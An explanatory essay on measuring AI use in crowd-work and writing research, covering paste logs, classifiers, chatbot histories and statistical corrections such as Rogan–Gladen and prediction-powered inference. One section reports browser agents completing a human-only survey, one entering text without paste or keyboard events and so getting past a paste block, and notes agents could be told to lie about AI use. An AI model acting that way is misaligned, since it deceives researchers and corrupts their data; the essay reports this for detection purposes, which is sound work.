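In the second experiment in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, run in July 2023, researchers randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summary task. Some could not paste, some saw the abstract only as an image, and some read a direct or indirect request not to use AI. The researchers estimated AI use with the classifier, by asking participants, and by checking for two signs that rarely occur without AI. One sign was a set of blank lines that ChatGPT's page added when people copied text in a certain way. The other was finishing faster than anyone could plausibly read the abstract and type the summary.

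| Version of the task | Classifier | Self-report | Two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Both | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Disabling pasting reduced AI use by about an eighth as measured by the classifier, by more than two-thirds by the participants' own reports, and by nearly nine-tenths by the two signs. The last figure is the least believable, because the two signs would have become rarer even if everyone had kept using ChatGPT. A person who can't paste can't leave ChatGPT's blank lines in the text box, and retyping a summary takes long enough to stay under the speed limit.

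Self-reports have a different weakness, because participants were evidently reluctant to admit using AI. Of the 31 who showed one of the two signs, only 11 said they had used it. The researchers suggest that strict measures may make people more reluctant to admit AI use afterwards.

The classifier uses only the submitted text, so blocking pasting doesn't directly affect it. Its estimate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%, but with about 80 people in each version, that drop could easily be chance. When the researchers analysed all nine versions together, though, disabling pasting significantly reduced AI use. A good number of people probably retyped ChatGPT's summaries, although some of the 24.1% must be human writing that the classifier misjudged.

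Two years later, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of these people still used AI, compared with the 83.7% flagged when people could paste. Most of that apparent drop may come from the change in method. With pasting blocked, the main rules no longer worked, so Xu and Malkin had to judge each response from other evidence in it. The question about AI use was the same in both versions, and the share of people answering "yes" fell only from 38.8% to 31.4%, a difference that could well be due to chance.

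Seven of the 51 people left no keystroke data, which had not happened in any other version of the survey. They had probably altered or disabled the script that logged keystrokes and blocked pasting, so they could paste freely. One response to a question about an ideal dinner guest was a 72-word recommendation of Ada Lovelace. Another 15 people gave answers that were useless regardless of who wrote them, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to leave pasting enabled and record it, at least on Mechanical Turk.

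They had more success when they politely asked people to agree to complete the survey without AI. On Prolific, the rules flagged none of the 50 people who received this request and four of the 50 who did not. Such a small difference could be due to chance. People also learned from the request that the researchers cared about AI use, so some may have hidden it better.

### Text that arrives without a paste event

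Some software can enter text into a form without the person doing anything that the page would recognise as pasting. Browser extensions can do this, as can browser agents, which are AI systems that read web pages and fill in forms by themselves. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents in their 2025 data, so in February 2026 they tested three on their own survey: Perplexity's, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each attempted the survey 90 times.

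Gemini refused every time, because the consent form showed that the survey needed answers from people. The other two often completed it. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the ordinary rules could detect it, and it got stuck whenever the page blocked pasting. Claude's agent produced neither paste events nor the usual keyboard events, and it completed 18 of 30 attempts on the page that blocked pasting.

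In a log that records only paste events, Claude's answers would look as if someone had typed them. A log that also records keystrokes would show text appearing in the box without any typing. The minute-by-minute snapshots that another team used to detect outside AI help would also reveal such text, unless the software types at a human pace. Xu and Malkin looked for tools that imitate human typing and found none in use, though they expect this could change.

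When the survey asked about AI use, Perplexity's agent admitted it in 27 of its 28 completed surveys, and Claude's agent named itself in 33 of 35. A question about AI use is therefore worth including, even if human participants tend to deny using AI. It won't catch every case, since a user could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently.

### Looking from the chatbot's side

A paste log records that text was pasted but not where it was written. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) instead examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They also obtained Prolific's records of when each worker started and finished every study, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

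The researchers first found 12,564 submissions, 1.76% of the total, during which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message. They then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of the study. The model identified such content in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total. The lead author's hand labels for 100 of the 12,564 submissions agreed fairly well with the model's (kappa = 0.76). The model's mistakes can't change the result much, because the rate would be only 1.76% even if every one of those conversations had been about the study.

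This figure is far below the 33% or more that the crowd-work studies found, but the findings are compatible. The crowd-work researchers chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT, whereas Sehgal and colleagues counted every kind of submission, including many that probably required little or no writing. Their figure also leaves out other chatbots, which 76.5% of the workers used more than once a month. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably ask for help more often than the average worker. It's unclear which of these differences matters more.

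Unlike a paste log, the chat histories contain no evidence that the AI's answer reached the researcher. Sehgal and colleagues say they can't verify whether or how workers used ChatGPT's output in what they submitted, so the 1% strictly measures help that workers obtained, whether or not they used it. A study that collected both chat histories and paste logs from the same people could show how often they pasted the answers they got.

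The histories show how much a paste log would probably miss. ChatGPT helped with free-form answers in 57.5% of the assisted submissions. In the other 42.5%, it helped only with other kinds of response, mostly choices, ratings, numbers and exact words. A worker can read "the answer is B" and click B without pasting anything. In an overlapping 40% of assisted submissions, there was only one exchange with ChatGPT. If the study had several open-ended questions, Xu and Malkin's rule of one paste per question would miss most of these workers. Their round-trip rule would also miss anyone who received an answer shorter than ten words.

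Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.40%. In a survey of 50 people, the result could depend on whether one or two such workers took part. This is another reason to give little weight to the difference between four flagged people and none.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. Others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so that no individual answer revealed AI use. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a statement about AI gave an estimate that 14.2% had used it. Yet 68.4% of the 408 workers had received such help from ChatGPT at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users resembled the 408, about 43% of everyone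 surveyed should have answered yes.

Embarrassment probably explains little of that gap, since the lists hid individual answers and still produced nearly the same result. The 408 workers had made an average of more than 1,700 submissions each, and someone with such a long history could easily forget asking ChatGPT one question during one of them. These workers may also have been more active on Prolific than the people surveyed, and so had more chances to use AI at least once.

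The researchers who commissioned the studies seem to have noticed very little of this help. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as the others. In 60 of the cases with a payment decision, the conversation with ChatGPT included the study's instruction not to use AI, and the researchers paid for all 60.

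## How errors in the measure change a study's results

Suppose a company's log shows copy events for 30% of the replies its staff write. Staff deleted the copied text from some of these replies, and they retyped or paraphrased AI text in some of the replies that have no copy event. A researcher who knows how often each error happens can estimate the share of replies that use AI text.

### From the copy rate to the rate of use

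Let p be the share of texts that use AI text and q the share with a copy event. The log detects a fraction Se (its sensitivity) of the real uses. It also has copy events for a fraction 1 − Sp of the texts without AI material, where Sp is its specificity. Adding the two gives

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Ashktorab and colleagues' table of copying and judged use gives a sensitivity of 0.683 and a specificity of 0.923. With those values, a copy rate of 30% implies

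p = (0.30 + 0.923 − 1) / (0.683 + 0.923 − 1) = 0.223 / 0.606 = 0.37.

So about 37% of the replies would use AI text. A copy rate can also be too high. With the same values, the misses and false alarms cancel out when about 20% of texts truly use AI. If only 5% did, the copy rate would be about 11%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to a language model's judgements of whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The model had an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the correction leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged but reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. The paper prints the raw and corrected rates side by side, so readers can see how much the correction changes the results.

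The corrected figure is also much less certain than the raw one. If the 30% came from 1,000 replies, its 95% confidence interval would be about 27% to 33%. The interval for the corrected 37% is wider, about 29% to 45%, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates from 272 answers. Even that interval assumes that the answers are independent and the raters are always right.

### Borrowed error rates

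The 37% estimate also depends on the company's log having the same error rates as the one at IBM, which counted clicks on one button beside very short suggestions. A log that also records Ctrl+C would miss fewer copies. People would be less likely to retype longer suggestions, and a chatbot's answers might influence what people write even if they copy nothing.

Correcting a copy rate with values borrowed from another study can make the estimate worse, as the council essays show. In the three groups for which Zhi and colleagues give both figures, 13 of 140 people (9%) copied AI text, while 33 (24%) described importing AI text into their essays. The IBM values would lower the estimate from 9% to 3%, further from the 24%, because they imply that 7.7% of texts would have a copy event even if nobody used the AI. For a copy rate below 7.7%, the corrected rate of use would be negative.

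If high overlap counts as use, copy events in the poetry experiment have a sensitivity of 0.56 and a specificity of 0.89. Correcting a 30% copy rate with those values gives an estimated use rate of 42%. Neither 37% nor 42% is a safe estimate for a third interface.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when people in the study copy, retype or delete text in different proportions from people in the calibration sample. A difference in how common AI use is doesn't by itself make it fail. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction on data whose true rate differed from the calibration sample's, and the correction's average error stayed close to zero.

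### Shrunken and invented differences

Many studies compare groups, and some researchers hope that errors in the log will cancel out. If both groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, subtracting one copy rate from the other gives

q₁ − q₂ = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₂).

With the IBM values, the observed difference is about 61% of the true one. If 60% of one group's texts and 40% of the other's use AI, the copy rates are 44% and 32%, so a 20-point difference is measured as 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a study needs about 250 texts per group, instead of the 95 it would need with an error-free measure. A small study may therefore find no significant difference when a substantial one exists.

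Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can create a difference from nothing. Suppose half the texts in both groups use AI and specificity is 0.92 in both, but the log detects 80% of the uses in one group and 50% in the other. The copy rates are then

0.80 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 44% and 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 29%.

An intervention that makes people write an answer before they see the AI's could easily do this. Someone with an empty text box can press the copy button and edit the result. Someone who already has an answer may want only one phrase or fact from the suggestion, and typing it into the draft is easier than pasting the whole suggestion and deleting most of it. User 220, for example, wrote an answer first and then reused the AI's wording without pressing the button. A study that counted copy events would report that writing first had cut AI use by a third, when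 writing first had only changed how people used the AI.

Ashktorab and colleagues avoided this error by relying on their raters. Their published table combines all the conditions, so it doesn't show whether the button missed more uses when people wrote first.

Checking the log on a combined sample from both groups wouldn't reveal the problem. In the example, the combined sensitivity is 65% and the specificity 92%, close to the IBM values. If the researcher used these combined values to correct both groups, the estimates would be 63% and 37%, and the false difference between the groups would grow from 15 points to 26.

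Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for the distortion:

observed difference − true difference = b₁ − b₂, where b = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)p.

For each group, b is the share of texts that are false alarms minus the share that are misses. It is 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21 for the group that writes first and 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06 for the other group. The difference between these two values accounts for the 15 points.

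Epidemiologists have known since the 1950s that errors in a measure can change a study's results, and Crayton found the same problem in a recent kind of experiment. Six language models answered questions about things that don't exist, such as invented films, and then received follow-up prompts with different wording. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer seemed to perform well overall, with an F1 score (an average of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916. Using its labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher when the follow-up expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. When a separate rater labelled the same replies, the difference was 2.3 points, and the true difference could have been zero.

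That rater was also a language model, so 2.3 isn't necessarily the true figure. The result shows that a good overall score is little evidence that a comparison is accurate. Crayton also tried correcting each group separately with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For another pair of prompts, this gave a difference of 3.2 points, but the 95% interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 because 48 calibration replies per prompt were far too few for a precise estimate.

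### Combining the log with a sample of judgements

A study can avoid borrowed error rates by having raters judge a random sample of its own texts. The simplest estimate of use, which doesn't need the log, is the share of sampled texts that the raters judged to use AI text. Prediction-powered inference can add information from the log, which covers every text.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for combining a few trusted labels with many predictions from a machine-learning system. A copy event can play the part of the prediction. If N texts have only a log and n texts have both a log and a judgement, the estimate is

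p̂ = copy rate in the N texts + (judged use − copy rate) in the n texts.

The term in brackets measures the log's error, and adding it removes that error on average. The method works without assumptions about why the log is wrong, but the judged texts must be a random sample of the texts the study is about.

Suppose 2,000 texts have a copy rate of 40%. Raters judge a further 200 texts, which have a copy rate of 38%, and find use in 51% of them. The estimated rate of use is 40 + (51 − 38) = 53%. This is higher than the raters' 51% because the judged sample happened to have a slightly lower copy rate than the larger sample.

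This plain version gives the log full weight, which can be too much. *PPI++* (2023) points out that when predictions are inaccurate, the result can be less precise than the judgements alone. Its remedy is a weight λ:

p̂ = judged use + λ × (copy rate in the N texts − copy rate in the n texts).

A λ of 0 ignores the log, and a λ of 1 gives the plain version. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best weight for yes-or-no labels is

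λ = N / (N + n) × (share used among copied texts − share used among uncopied texts).

In the IBM data, the raters judged that 91% of answers with a copy event had been used, compared with 27% of those without one. For 2,000 logged texts and 200 judged ones, λ is therefore about 10/11 × 0.634 = 0.58. In the example, the estimate becomes 51 + 0.58 × 2, or about 52%.

The standard errors, for judgements alone, the plain version and the tuned version, are

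- √[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.2495/200) = 0.035
- √[q(1 − q)/N + V/n] = √(0.2386/2000 + 0.1856/200) = 0.032
- √[p(1 − p)/n × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))] = √(0.2495/200 × 0.651) = 0.0285

V is the variance of the difference between judged use and copying. It equals the share of texts on which the log and the rater's judgement differ, minus (p − q)². The last formula uses r, the correlation between copying and judged use, which is 0.62 here.

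Without a log, raters would have to judge about 307 texts to match the tuned version's precision, so the 2,000 logged texts save about 107 judgements. Logging an unlimited number of texts would reduce the standard error only from 0.0285 to 0.0277, because the log is too loosely related to whether people use the text.

Tuning is essential when the log is poor, because the untuned estimate can be less precise than one based on the judgements alone. If the log detected only 40% of uses, with a specificity of 90% and true use of 50%, the standard error would be 0.039 without tuning, compared with 0.035 for the judgements alone.

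The Rogan–Gladen correction is even less precise, with a standard error of 0.048 if the researcher estimates sensitivity and specificity from the same 200 judged texts and applies them to the 2,000 others. It uses the judgements only to estimate the log's errors, not as direct evidence of the rate of use. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the plain version is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the log is perfect. Rogan–Gladen is still useful if researchers have reliable error rates for the same interface but cannot judge a random sample of the study's own texts.

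*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the plain version of the method is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the tuned version also has a counterpart in survey sampling. Mozer warns that predictions can be wrong to different extents in different groups, which matters when estimating the effect of a treatment. The remedy is to judge a random sample in each group and calculate each group's estimate separately. With 200 judged and 2,000 logged texts per group, the write-first example would on average give a difference of zero, with a 95% interval of about 8 points on either side, which is narrow enough to rule out the false 15-point difference.

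### Several texts from each person

These standard errors assume that every text comes from a different person, so they are too small if each person writes several texts, as in the IBM experiment.

Broska and Howes (2026) extend the method to such data in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*. They tested it on television footage, using a face recognition system and some human labels to estimate how often Japan's prime minister was on screen. When they ignored the similarity between frames of the same broadcast, their 95% intervals contained the right answer only 25% to 54% of the time. Their corrected intervals contained it 93% to 95% of the time in all but one setting, where very few broadcasts had labels.

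For judgements alone, their formula multiplies the variance by Kish's factor, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, if raters judge all m texts by each sampled person. If they judge a random fraction f of everyone's texts, the factor is only 1 + (m − 1) × f × ICC. The table uses their results to give standard errors, in percentage points, for 2,200 texts by 275 people, assuming an ICC of 0.3 for both copying and use.

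| Method | All texts independent | 200 judged texts spread over everyone | All eight texts by 25 people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements alone | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Log and judgements, plain | 3.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Log and judgements, tuned | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Choosing which 200 texts to judge matters much more here than choosing a formula. Judging every text from a few people may be convenient, because a rater has to learn each task only once, but it increases the standard error by more than 50%. Judging texts from many people instead loses very little precision.

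### Gratitude letters and rejected suggestions

Two studies from late 2026 show how much a study's results can depend on defining AI use by events. In the gratitude-writing experiment, Bui and colleagues calculated each person's acceptance rate as the number of suggestions accepted with Tab, divided by the number accepted or rejected. Continuing to type counted as a rejection. The average rate was 18% for people writing a reflection and 12% for people writing a letter.

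People who accepted more suggestions felt that the text was less their own. The correlation was −0.43, the strongest in that part of the analysis. The finding is sound for accepting suggestions with Tab, but it's less clear whether it also holds for using the AI more broadly. One participant wrote that the suggested text "spurred my thought process" but usually didn't accept it, so that person's log would contain mostly rejections.

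If the errors in the acceptance rate were random, they would weaken the correlation, and the real link between use and ownership would be stronger than −0.43. But the errors probably aren't random. When a writer puts a suggestion into their own words, the log records it as rejected, and the writer probably feels that the sentence is theirs because they typed it. In Zindulka and colleagues' memory experiment, people usually claimed an AI's idea as their own if they had written the sentence. These writers have a low acceptance rate and a strong sense of ownership, which makes the correlation more negative even if they took many ideas from the AI. The real link could therefore be weaker than −0.43.

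The difference between 18% and 12% has the same weakness. Suppose both groups used a quarter of the suggestions, but letter writers more often reworded them to sound like themselves. If people pressed Tab for 72% of the uses in reflections and 48% in letters, the acceptance rates would be 18% and 12%. Typing habits also affect the rate. Suggestions appeared at pauses, so someone who paused often would reject more of them than a fluent typist who accepted the same number.

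The experiment's main comparisons don't have this problem, because they rest on random assignment and questionnaires. Bui and colleagues also warn designers against treating high acceptance as a goal. They logged every inline suggestion and saved the final texts, so raters could still check a random sample of rejected suggestions, ideally one or two per person.

### Sessions labelled "human-only"

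Davalos and Zhang used events to sort whole sessions. They called a CoAuthor writing session "minimal-AI" if it had fewer than three AI insertions, and a programming record "human-only" if it had no accepted completion and no text copied from the chat. They trained a classifier to recognise each kind of session from features such as pauses and the size of insertions. The classifier separated ordinary AI use from minimal or no use poorly, with an F1 score of 0.59 for the human-only programming records. They conclude that timing can be used to detect wholesale delegation but not ordinary assistance.

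Some of that trouble could come from wrong labels. A programmer who reads the chatbot's answer and types it out leaves no copy event, so a classifier that correctly detected AI use would be marked wrong. But wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If 18 of the 88 human-only records contained retyped AI code, a perfect classifier would still score 0.89. About 51 would have to be mislabelled for its score to fall to 0.59. Davalos and Zhang's conclusion therefore holds even if a fair amount of AI use went unrecorded.

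Davalos and Zhang's near-perfect results for delegation depend much more on how they defined it. No public collection contains delegated sessions, so they simulated them. In the simulated writing sessions, one to three pasted blocks made up 90–98% of the document, and light editing followed. The classifier detected almost all of these sessions, with an F1 score of 0.998, and mistook only one of 1,447 real writing sessions for delegation. Someone who retypes an AI essay at a steady pace has delegated just as much, but they acknowledge that features based only on timing would miss it.

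Suppose 50 of 1,000 students hand in an AI's essay, and 17 of them retype it. The classifier would flag the other 33. If 3% of the 950 honest students drafted their essays in another program and pasted them in, it might also flag about 29 of them. The total of 62 would be fairly close to the true 50, but almost half the flags would be wrong. Davalos and Zhang say a flag should be used only to start a conversation.

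CoAuthor's 1,447 sessions come from 63 writers, about 23 each, but the public data don't identify who wrote which session, so researchers can't make the usual adjustment for multiple texts by the same writer. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) within writers were 0.3, the variance of a simple average would be about 7.6 times what 1,447 independent sessions would give.

### When the raters are wrong

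Every correction so far treats the raters' judgement as the truth. If raters detect a share s of real uses and wrongly find use in a share a of independent texts, the rate they report is

r = s × p + a × (1 − p).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives this result for people who check an AI's answers, and the result applies equally to people who look for AI text. Prediction-powered inference then estimates r instead of p, so collecting more judgements narrows the interval around the wrong value.

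If s and a are known, the same algebra as before gives

p = (r − a) / (s − a).

In the IBM experiment, the measured rate of use, r, was 52%. If the raters detected 90% of uses (s) and wrongly counted 15% of independent answers as uses (a), true use was about 50%, so their errors nearly cancelled. If they detected 95% of uses but wrongly counted 30% of independent answers, true use was 34%. Such a high false alarm rate is conceivable when an accurate suggestion and the answer come from the same document. A study can estimate a by giving raters answers from people who never saw the suggestion, and s by giving them commissioned paraphrases of it.

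Raters' mistakes also affect how accurate the log appears. Suppose half the texts contain AI-generated text, and the log's true sensitivity is 80% and its true specificity 92%. Suppose also that raters correctly identify 90% of the texts that contain AI-generated text and wrongly flag 15% of those that don't. If the raters' errors are unrelated to the log's, the log will appear to have a sensitivity of only 70% and a specificity of 84%. Some of the IBM log's apparent misses could therefore be rater errors.

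Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Shared mistakes can distort a comparison even when the average is right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated pairs of raters who tended to be wrong about the same difficult texts. When they treated the pair's combined label as the truth, their estimate of how strongly the label was related to another variable was at least 41% too small, and none of the 95% intervals in 1,000 runs contained the true value. The estimated overall rate of the label was off by less than one percentage point, because misses and false alarms nearly cancelled.

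Their solution is to have an expert judge a random subset of the texts that the raters judged. The expert can review a larger share of the texts on which the raters disagree, but must also review some on which they agree, and the researcher must know each text's chance of selection. In their tests, reviewing 10–25% of the texts worked well.

The method assumes that the expert is right. For AI use, an expert who has only the suggestion and the final text will be misled by the same coincidences as everyone else, so the expert needs more evidence, such as a draft from before the suggestion, a screen recording or the writer's own account. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes an alternative that combines several imperfect labels without needing a perfect one, but it depends on assumptions that a study's design can't guarantee. Cases where all the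 raters see the same chance resemblance would be difficult for any such method.

Statistical methods also can't determine what should count as use. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that prediction-powered methods tend to address errors in labels, not the choice of definition. In the invented library example, rater 1 found direct use in 40% of the replies and some use in 64%. Both figures can be correct, so a study should report both if its conclusion depends on which one it uses.

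### What to log, sample and report

A study of AI-assisted writing should log enough for someone else to judge use later:

- the exact text of every suggestion and when it appeared, including suggestions the writer ignored
- copies by button and by keyboard, pastes and acceptances, with the text involved
- regular snapshots of the draft, especially just before a suggestion appears, and the final text
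- an anonymous code for each writer, so that others can allow for repeated texts

If the interface makes suggestions automatically, it can hide a randomly chosen few from the writer. The rate at which writers then type something similar to a hidden suggestion directly measures how often matches occur by coincidence in the same task.

Raters should then judge a random sample from each experimental group, spread over as many writers as possible. Choosing only suspicious texts can help show how the log fails, but not how often. About 200 texts per group are enough to estimate a difference to within roughly 8 points if every text has a different author and the log is about as good as IBM's. The sample should also include texts by people who never saw the suggestion, and the raters shouldn't know which texts these are.

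The paper should include the two-by-two table of copying and judged use for each group, so that readers can calculate other results from it. It should also give the raw and corrected rates, the raters' agreement before they discussed any text, how the researchers chose the texts to be judged, and confidence intervals that account for several texts per person. It should state whether each percentage is a share of suggestions, texts or people, because these can differ greatly.

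Researchers who can't afford raters should label their result a copy rate, not a rate of use, and show what rates of use it would imply under a range of plausible errors. For example, if sensitivity is between 50% and 90% and specificity is between 85% and 95%, a copy rate of 30% is compatible with true use of 20% to 56%.
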